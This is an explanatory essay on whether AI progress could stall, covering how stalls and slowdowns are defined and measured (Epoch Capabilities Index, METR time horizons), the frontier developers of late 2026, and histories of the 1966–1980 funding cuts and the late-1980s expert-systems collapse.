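# Could AI progress stall again? Past AI winters, the limits on growth, and the few organisations that build frontier models

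## What counts as a stall, and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do tasks that otherwise require human thought. The field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and has since been through at least one AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Today's can write, program and answer questions on many subjects. A small number of companies train them at great expense, and people disagree about whether the models could stop getting better.

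Part of the disagreement is about what "stall" means. Someone who predicts a stall in AI may mean that investors will withdraw their money, that the best systems will stop improving, that they will improve more slowly, or that companies will keep their best work private, so outsiders can't see the progress. These events have different causes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

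### Winter, stall, slowdown and hidden progress

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, add a fall in progress to their definition. That is common usage, but it settles by definition something that needs evidence, namely whether research stops moving when the money goes. Their own material is a good reason to keep the two apart. The histories of AI that they collected show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, yet research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make the Web's contents readable by reasoning software, boomed in the second half of that period. (Their evidence comes from counts of publications, so it shows how busy researchers were and not how capable the software became.)

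A stall is a period in which the best AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop, whatever happens to funding. A slowdown is continued improvement at a clearly lower rate than before. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats the two as separate scenarios. In the stall scenario, as the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, systems in 2030 are roughly where they were in 2025. They are quick at some tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need constant checking. In the slowdown scenario, systems have become useful assistants that remember what matters and correct their own errors over longer tasks, but they still cannot robustly learn new skills. The historical analogue for the stall is the speed of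 passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The analogue for the slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which continued after its best decades but with fewer finds. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts futures by whether the rate of advance has slowed, continued or taken off, and has no separate trajectory for a halt.

The fourth event concerns what outsiders can see. The internal frontier is the most capable system inside any developer, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable system that outsiders can use or test, and the release lag is the time a capability takes to get from the first to the second. If the lag grows, the public frontier can stop advancing while the internal frontier keeps advancing. A gap between the two has already occurred. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues note, an experimental OpenAI model solved International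 Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and OpenAI had not released it.

In August 2026 the whole field looked idle for a few weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down for safety. But Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in a Hindi daily newspaper, lists a new OpenAI flagship in September and then twelve large models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November. These releases make a technical dead end unlikely, though they do not prove that the unreleased models were improving in August.

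The line between public and private frontier models is also unclear, because some models are available to some outsiders but not to most. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic similarly restricts Claude Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos as having the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards.

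Any of these events can bring on another. Bengio and colleagues argue that if AI fails to earn back what companies spend on it, they may cut their investment sharply. The computing power available for training would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would have to come mainly from better methods. A winter could therefore lead to a slowdown, and perhaps to a stall. But investor confidence and technical progress need not move together. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described an AI market that stayed nervous even after Anthropic's stock-market debut at a valuation of 1.3 trillion dollars, in the same weeks as reports that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's development work. Investor nervousness is far from a funding collapse, and a debut at that valuation is evidence against one.

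### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and changes those strengths to reduce its errors. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

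The first large stage is pre-training. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material, then train the network on it. For text, they typically train the network to predict what comes next. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Developers may then train the model further on examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code runs, which is easy to repeat on a huge scale because it needs no human judge. Such checks are harder to devise for fields like legal reasoning, and experts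 disagree about how far the gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to those fields.

More compute also helps after training, when a system answers a question. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that answered directly gave "sugar cube", while a reasoning system went through a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean. On hard mathematics and science questions, writing out more steps raises scores substantially without changing the trained network.

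One stage of development can flatten while the finished systems go on improving, so disappointing pre-training results alone do not show that AI progress has stalled. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from reinforcement learning and other post-training, and from compute used when models run, rather than from larger models alone, though larger training runs still helped.

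Weaker developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can spread a capability quickly, but it needs a stronger model to copy and so cannot directly advance the frontier. When weaker developers catch up, that does not by itself show that the leading developers are still making progress.

### Compute, data and algorithms

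Researchers usually credit AI progress to three inputs, two of which are compute and data. With more compute, developers can train larger models on more data, let finished models work longer on each answer, and run more experiments. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. Data is the material that models learn from, and both its amount and its quality matter. It includes synthetic data, which developers generate, often with other models.

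The third input is algorithms, the methods used to train and run a model. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that the same capability takes less compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but which does better on a range of tests.

The inputs can partly replace one another, so a shortage of one need not halt progress. But they are linked, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that use compute. A fall in spending on chips could therefore eventually slow the search for methods that would make up for it. Inputs are also not the same as capability, since companies could keep buying more chips every year and get less and less improvement from them.

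### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual way to measure a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark can't measure much further improvement, so scores level off as they would in a stall.

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to get round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Three mathematics tests in Epoch AI's published data show why one benchmark is not enough. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, but 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a harder test of competition problems. GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 87% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder still. GSM8K had little room left to show improvement over GPT-4, while most 2024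 models scored about zero on FrontierMath. Because many models have results on more than one benchmark, a statistical model can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others and put models and benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4 scores 125.7 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 150.

The formula is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model (its ECI), $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark, $\alpha_b$ a number for how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the bracket is zero. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 50% on it, one at 150 about 88%, and one at 125 about 5%.

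Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. On a chart of the best score over time, a stall would appear as a flat line and a slowdown as a line that rises less steeply. Small differences call for caution, because old scores can shift whenever new results come in and developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Google DeepMind, which also develops frontier models, paid for the paper behind the method and its researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch alone.

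### The time horizon

The other measure, the time horizon, has a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI-testing organisation METR updates from time to time, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

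Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. One of the tasks used by Kwa and colleagues, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes a person 56 minutes. A hypothetical model with a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes and a steepness of 0.86, using natural logarithms, should succeed half the time on that script, about 83% of the time on a nine-minute bug fix, and about 14% of the time on an eight-hour job of speeding up a trading program. Its 80% time horizon would be about 11 minutes,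 which is consistent with their finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Horizon estimates for individual models are rough. A METR note (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The slope of the trend is more certain, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work: those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, so a flat line above that level could simply mean that METR lacked hard enough tasks.

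When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to repeated doubling of the horizon. If the horizon instead grew by the same number of minutes every month, progress would be steady in minutes but would slow on the ECI, so any claim of a slowdown has to specify the scale.

Neither measure regularly tracks developers' most advanced unreleased models. METR publishes estimates only once a model is public, and it skips some releases. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published the history of one of its own measures, pre-training perplexity, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and lower is better. Publishing it would let outsiders follow pre-training before a model's release,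 if they trusted the developer's figures, but it leaves out whatever the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning and from working for longer.

### The frontier developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead frontier AI development, and all three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but he compares revenue and valuation as well as models. On capability alone, Google is hard to leave out, because PYMNTS reported that the Anthropic model that topped one independent index that month overtook a Google model to do so. Meta is usually named fourth, and a longer list would include xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

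Few organisations build frontier models, mainly because of the cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for one frontier training run at about 500 million dollars and cite projections of 1 to 10 billion for the next generation. A developer also needs a very large number of scarce chips, and researchers who know how to use them.

### What each kind of evidence can bear on

History provides evidence mostly about winters. It can show that AI funding can collapse, what set off a collapse and how research fared afterwards, but it contains no earlier case of the present methods reaching their limits. Financial data provide more direct evidence about winters, since they show whether revenue is keeping up with spending. They bear on capability only indirectly, through the compute that the money buys.

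The measured trend in AI capability is the most direct evidence of whether progress has stalled or slowed. It covers the most capable public models up to the last one tested, and extending it further assumes that whatever drove the trend will persist. Researchers test that assumption by estimating how long compute, data and algorithmic progress can keep growing and at what point each would run short. The main weakness of these studies is that nobody can confidently calculate how much capability those inputs will produce.

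Studies of concentration help estimate how many organisations would have to falter or hold back before the frontier stopped moving, and how much of the research outsiders can read. Release decisions and training pauses are the main evidence on hidden progress, but much of this evidence consists of developers' own statements about systems that nobody else can examine. Expert forecasts are the only evidence here that is directly about the future. However, two forecasters who both expect a "slowdown" may have different events in mind, and most forecasters have only public information about the frontier.

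## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1980 and the dispute over a first winter

Popular histories of AI usually list two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. Nearly everyone accepts the second, but the first is disputed. Funders clearly turned against some AI research during the first period, and American agencies had largely given up on machine translation even earlier. The dispute is over whether those decisions amounted to a winter for the whole field, or whether most of it kept growing while a few famous laboratories struggled for a decade.

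### Early promises and machine translation

The standard account begins with promises that AI researchers could not keep. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. He expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems within ten years. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes these forecasts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Haigh points out that researchers in computer graphics, databases and other areas also made overoptimistic predictions, though theirs, unlike Simon's, eventually came true.

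The first big cut came in machine translation. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded research in the field for about a decade, mainly to get English versions of Russian scientific papers. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise all three agencies.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no computer had produced useful translations of general scientific text without a human editor, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project tried to produce usable translations, but its edited output took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. The committee printed samples from four systems working on the same Russian article about space biology,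 one of which turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". In a test with physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

Ten years earlier, a demonstration system had produced readable sentences about gasoline and dynamite. It handled only simple or selected text, and the committee called such early results deceptively encouraging. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks it was unfair to compare a system built for a few chosen sentences with general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental. But he agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify what the government had spent on them.

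Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee did not advocate further spending on machine translation research, but ALPAC also recommended support for practical aids to human translators and for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which could include experiments in translation. Some of the scientists who reviewed the report feared that agencies would cut computational linguistics as well, so the committee's chairman, John Pierce, added an estimate that the field needed 2.5 to 3 million dollars a year. By the committee's count, the government had spent about 20 million dollars on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. That averages about 2 million dollars a year, less than Pierce was requesting for basic research on language.

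Instead, according to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and interest in the subject became almost shameful. But he also shows that the report was not the only cause. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown had received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project had stopped in 1964. Other projects outlived the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Two of the committee's members were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field. The report probably spread and deepened a loss of confidence that had already begun.

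### What Lighthill recommended

In Britain the critic was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who did not work in AI. The Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view to help it decide on a growing number of grant applications. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes the council as the main funder of British university research. Lighthill spent about two months on the survey. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, reports that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey the next year with responses from other scientists, in a collection now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

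Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots. By robots he meant any devices that imitated human abilities without replacing people at useful work, including chess programs. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than researchers had hoped for, but he thought the bridge had failed. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, and chess masters beat them easily. Programs succeeded only when their designers put in a great deal of human knowledge about one problem, and general-purpose programs were always disappointing.

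Lighthill made a partial exception for a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table top and carry out instructions to stack them. He admired the program and acknowledged that it had revived some researchers' optimism about AI as a whole. But he doubted that the method would work for a wider range of subjects, because it took a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about the blocks.

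Lighthill supported two of his three categories and did not tell the council to stop funding AI. He offered no "detailed costed recommendations" and left the decisions to the council. The published version omits his comments on particular British research. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he valued AI as a tool for other work and was far more dismissive of "pure" research into AI itself. But he also predicted that the bridge would lose prestige and then funding, and that AI would break up into its applications. Because the council funded research and had commissioned the report, his forecast worked much like a recommendation.

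Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, was among those who replied. He saw the middle category as basic research with its own clear aim, to discover what general mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He found it hard to see how automation and brain modelling could flourish without this research. The two disagreed mainly because Lighthill judged general AI research by what it had contributed to other fields, while Sutherland thought it was a science in its own right.

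Lighthill was also less independent than he appeared. Agar concludes that the council steered him at the outset. Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. In both accounts, the council had doubts before Lighthill started, so his report is weak evidence that a single hostile review can turn a satisfied funder against a field.

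Even so, the damage in Britain was real. An overview attached to the online copy of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until September 1982. Lighthill later claimed that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI to flourish at Edinburgh. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Agar notes that in 1982 two reviewers recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

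### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill identified one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of items grows far faster than the number of items, so a program that must search the combinations quickly runs out of time.

Suppose a program stores $n$ facts and has to find the group of facts that solves a problem. Each fact is either in the group or out of it, so there are $2^n$ possible groups. With 20 facts there are about a million groups, and a computer that checks a million per second finishes in about a second. With 40 facts the same search takes nearly 13 days, and with 60 it takes about 36,500 years.

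A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is roughly a thousand. Lighthill had this in mind when he wrote that the explosion rapidly cancelled out the benefits of more computer power in theorem proving. The explosion also explains why success on a small problem, such as a table top with a few blocks, was poor evidence that a program could solve larger ones.

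Researchers usually got round the problem by using heuristics, which for Lighthill meant stored human knowledge that lets a program skip most of the possibilities. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the likely structures of molecules from mass spectrometer data. It did well because its designers had studied in great detail how chemical structures relate to the measurements. Lighthill considered the need for heuristics a serious setback to the more ambitious versions of AI, because the intelligence came from people and the knowledge that made DENDRAL good at chemistry was no use for anything else.

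The mathematics of the time gave the pessimists some support. Haigh recounts that when AI researchers analysed their main problems in planning, learning and reasoning, they found that most were NP-complete or harder. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly as the problem gets larger.

This is a strong argument against exhaustive search but a weaker one against AI in general, because a useful program does not have to solve every case or look at every combination. Lighthill reported that people who had studied the work generally thought systems able to learn over a large and general body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate about anything after that. Frontier models are systems of this kind, and they came later. The obstacle was real for the methods of the 1970s, but researchers eventually made progress with different ones.

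### The change at ARPA

The standard account ends in the United States, where Lighthill's criticisms supposedly led other funders to ask harder questions. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether or how one attack on a controversial British laboratory set off an international collapse in funding. He points instead to a change in American law at about the same time.

The most important funder of AI in the 1960s was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA supported research groups that its managers knew, without holding formal competitions or requiring the groups to deliver anything specific. J. C. R. Licklider, who first ran its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty. After giving MIT a great deal of ARPA's money, he went back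 there to direct Project MAC, an ARPA-funded project that included the university's AI group. He later returned to ARPA for a second term.

Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs, a change Haigh dates to 1973. ARPA became DARPA, with the D for Defense. The agency now required a more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its money. Responsibility for basic research shifted increasingly to the civilian National Science Foundation.

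Congress acted because of Vietnam-era concerns that the military had too much power over university research, and AI's failures played no part in the decision. The episode suggests that AI funding can fall for political reasons even when the research is going well, and that a funding cut is not in itself evidence of technical failure.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh accepts that the most visible laboratories may have suffered, but denies that AI as a whole went through a winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by roughly 23% a year in what should have been the worst years of the winter, compared with about 19% a year over the previous four. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between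 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing can't explain the rise.

Other signs point the same way. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded an independent American AI association in 1979. Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which plots how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books, and found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" grew steadily from 1970 to 1980.

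Haigh argues that people remember a winter, even though the field was growing, because the cuts fell mainly on a few elite laboratories. These were hit hardest because only they had received large ARPA contracts through informal agreements. Their researchers were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience became the history of the field. They certainly had a large influence on how others learned the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2023, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 and notes that all eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

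The explanation is plausible, but the membership figures measure interest in AI rather than funding. Someone could join SIGART without having a grant or doing any AI research. In the 1980s, SIGART's own bulletin included in American AI research a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could also have kept growing after funding fell if students trained on the grants of the 1960s were still entering the field.

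By Haigh's own account, mentions of AI in books stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually called a golden age, when ARPA was spending freely. Haigh treats this as a reason to doubt the usual division into summers and winters. But it also shows that mentions and funding can move in different directions, so rising mentions in the 1970s cannot show that funding held up.

Historians would need yearly totals of AI grants from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the British research council to settle the question of funding, and Haigh gives none. Even the most famous figure from the period, the 20 million dollars for machine translation, is uncertain. Hutchins estimates that spending on research in the United States was nearer 12 or 13 million, because much of the military money probably went on computer equipment.

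Still, a winter also requires a fall in interest, and Haigh's evidence makes that very unlikely. The 1970s therefore do not qualify as a winter for the field as a whole, regardless of what happened to grants. Britain comes closer, because the research council and much of the academic establishment lost confidence at the same time. The term fits American machine translation well, though that was one application of computing and its decline began in the early 1960s.

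Membership figures and publication counts do not measure capability, so they cannot establish whether AI systems stalled. DENDRAL and Winograd's program are evidence of advances around 1970, but two programs are too few to establish a trend, and there was no measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index to track one.

### Why a few funders mattered so much

Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so vulnerable to government agencies. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work. The research needed large and expensive computers. And for decades AI produced no technology with clear commercial potential, so laboratories had little chance of replacing a lost grant with sales or private investment. Haigh suggests that this third reason was perhaps the most important. It is also where today's frontier developers differ most from the early laboratories, since they have paying customers.

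Dependence on a few sponsors also helps explain the extravagant promises. A laboratory that could survive only by persuading a government agency that success was close had a strong reason to say so, and the agency had a reason to cut funding when success did not come. Lighthill wrote that where military agencies paid for research, scientists commonly avoided disagreeing in public, hoping to protect the total budget. Sponsors would then hear few doubts from inside the field, and criticism from an outsider could come as a shock.

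Having few funders seems to have done more harm than having few laboratories. ALPAC advised all three agencies that had been paying for machine translation, so its negative judgement reached every major American government sponsor at once. In Britain, one council's loss of confidence affected the whole country. In the United States, one law changed the terms on which the largest funder could give money. Because laboratories depended on the same few decisions, they could lose funding together even if their own work had not failed.

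Having few laboratories also added to the risk by making them easy targets. According to the sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, the concentration of talent and publicity at Edinburgh, along with the emphasis on research over teaching, provoked hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Concentration also had advantages, because a funder can back a small group quickly and for years, though it can also withdraw quickly. Haigh calls ARPA's early record in computing spectacular and credits its informal way of giving money with advances in computer graphics, in the sharing of one computer among many users, and in the networks that became the internet.

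Research held up better where it had other sources of support. SIGART grew across a much wider range of universities than the few that ARPA had favoured. Hutchins notes that machine translation continued to progress in Europe and Japan after American agencies had lost interest. The University of Texas project ended in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

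## The collapse of the expert systems industry and how far it resembles the present

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply the recorded knowledge of human specialists to a narrow kind of problem. The AI laboratories of the 1960s had depended on grants, but the expert systems industry had products, private investors and paying customers. Its collapse is therefore the closest historical parallel to a collapse of the AI industry today.

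### How an expert system worked

An expert system consists mainly of if-then rules and an inference engine. The rules contain a specialist's knowledge. The engine is a general-purpose program that checks which rules fit the facts of a case and adds their conclusions to those facts.

Take an invented system with two rules for checking computer orders:

- If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
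- If the order includes a disk controller and the cabinet has no free slot for it, add an expansion cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is already full. At first only the disk-drive rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller doesn't fit in the cabinet, so the cabinet rule now applies too, and the engine adds an expansion cabinet. It doesn't need a rule linking disk drives to cabinets. This is forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as the need for an expansion cabinet, and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

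Keeping the rules separate from the engine had practical advantages. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used the example of payroll software. An ordinary payroll program encodes the tax rules only in a form that lets it calculate pay, so a programmer would have to recode them before it could give tax advice. A system with explicit rules could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change someone's tax.

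Developers could also reuse the engine. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. They extracted its reasoning program and called it EMYCIN, a "shell" that they could fill with rules from another field. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how "knowledge engineers" supplied the rules. They interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they traced the error back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to match a good professional's decisions.

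The design works badly when the facts behind its rules change. If the manufacturer in the invented example brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, the disk-drive rule will add a part that the customer doesn't need, and perhaps a cabinet to hold it. Someone has to notice the mistake, amend the rule and check every other rule that relied on it, which is easy with two rules but very hard with thousands.

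### What XCON saved and what it cost

The industry's showpiece was XCON, originally called R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, to turn customers' requirements for VAX computers into complete specifications the factory could build. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy.

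XCON's first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved it more than 40 million dollars a year, while Middlesex University gives a figure of 25 million for XCON alone. Both figures could be right, because DEC's covers two systems. But DEC was advertising its own success, so the true saving may have been smaller.

XCON soon outgrew Feigenbaum's few hundred rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. He takes the number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), in which members of DEC's team looked back on a decade of work. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, a short online account,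 assigns all 59 to XCON, but Haigh's count covers all of DEC's internal expert systems.

Even so, XCON was probably a good investment. If each of those 59 people had cost DEC 150,000 dollars a year, a high estimate for 1989, the total would have been just under 9 million dollars, far less than either estimate of the savings. This excludes computers and the time of the experts the engineers consulted. Upkeep was a bigger problem for companies that wanted to copy DEC. They needed the same kind of specialist team when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages, and few had a task on which a program could save tens of millions of dollars.

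### Public money, private money and the Lisp machine

Governments encouraged the boom because they were afraid of falling behind. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for the 1990s that would process knowledge and let people use ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for massive public investment in expert systems, warning that without it Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with its Alvey programme and Europe with one called ESPRIT.

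DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising Congress direct military applications and choosing self-driving vehicles as a test case. Haigh notes that the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. Kahn (2025) reports in *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?*, a history for Fortune magazine, that the programme eventually gave over $100 million to more than 90 university AI projects.

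By 1985 American corporations were putting more than a billion dollars into expert systems, according to Kahn, and at the peak nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 said they had deployed one. Haigh describes the boom as a government-funded bubble. That fits its origins and much of the research, but by these figures private customers supplied more money than Strategic Computing's university grants.

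Some of the money went on special hardware. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Several companies, two of them MIT spin-offs, sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed for the language. These machines often came with better programming tools than researchers could get elsewhere.

### The warning of 1984

Some researchers saw trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the 1984 annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale (not XCON's John McDermott) opened by describing a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, and the Fifth Generation project would go nowhere. Every startup would fail, large companies would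 lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Kahn credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with coining the term "AI winter" at this conference, but in the transcript McDermott introduces it as a name that some people already used.

McDermott didn't expect this to happen, even in a milder form. Schank, also at Yale, was more worried because large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and research would lose both its government money and its business support.

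Others on the panel disagreed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some hardware and expert system companies to fail, but thought government funding would hold steady and probably rise. John McDermott doubted that customers would turn against AI just because they had hoped for more, since a helpful program would still please them. But when someone in the audience asked McDermott for successful expert systems other than his own, he listed several and admitted that he didn't know how much the companies used them or what they saved. Even at the height of the boom, a man from a Fortune 50 company told the panel that his AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

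### How the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, AAAI 2026) explains that companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and the makers of specialised machines couldn't keep up. Kahn dates the turning point to a new Sun workstation in 1987 and says the market for Lisp machines disappeared within a year, along with a lot of venture capital. The software could survive without the special hardware. IntelliCorp, for example, converted its expert system shell to run on personal computers.

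Strategic Computing was also struggling. Its speech recognition work went well, but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Its leaders then moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Kahn attributes much of this to Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing research in 1987, disliked expert systems and slashed their funding. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, reports that DARPA's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988. If those figures are right, the cut came later or more gradually than Kahn suggests.

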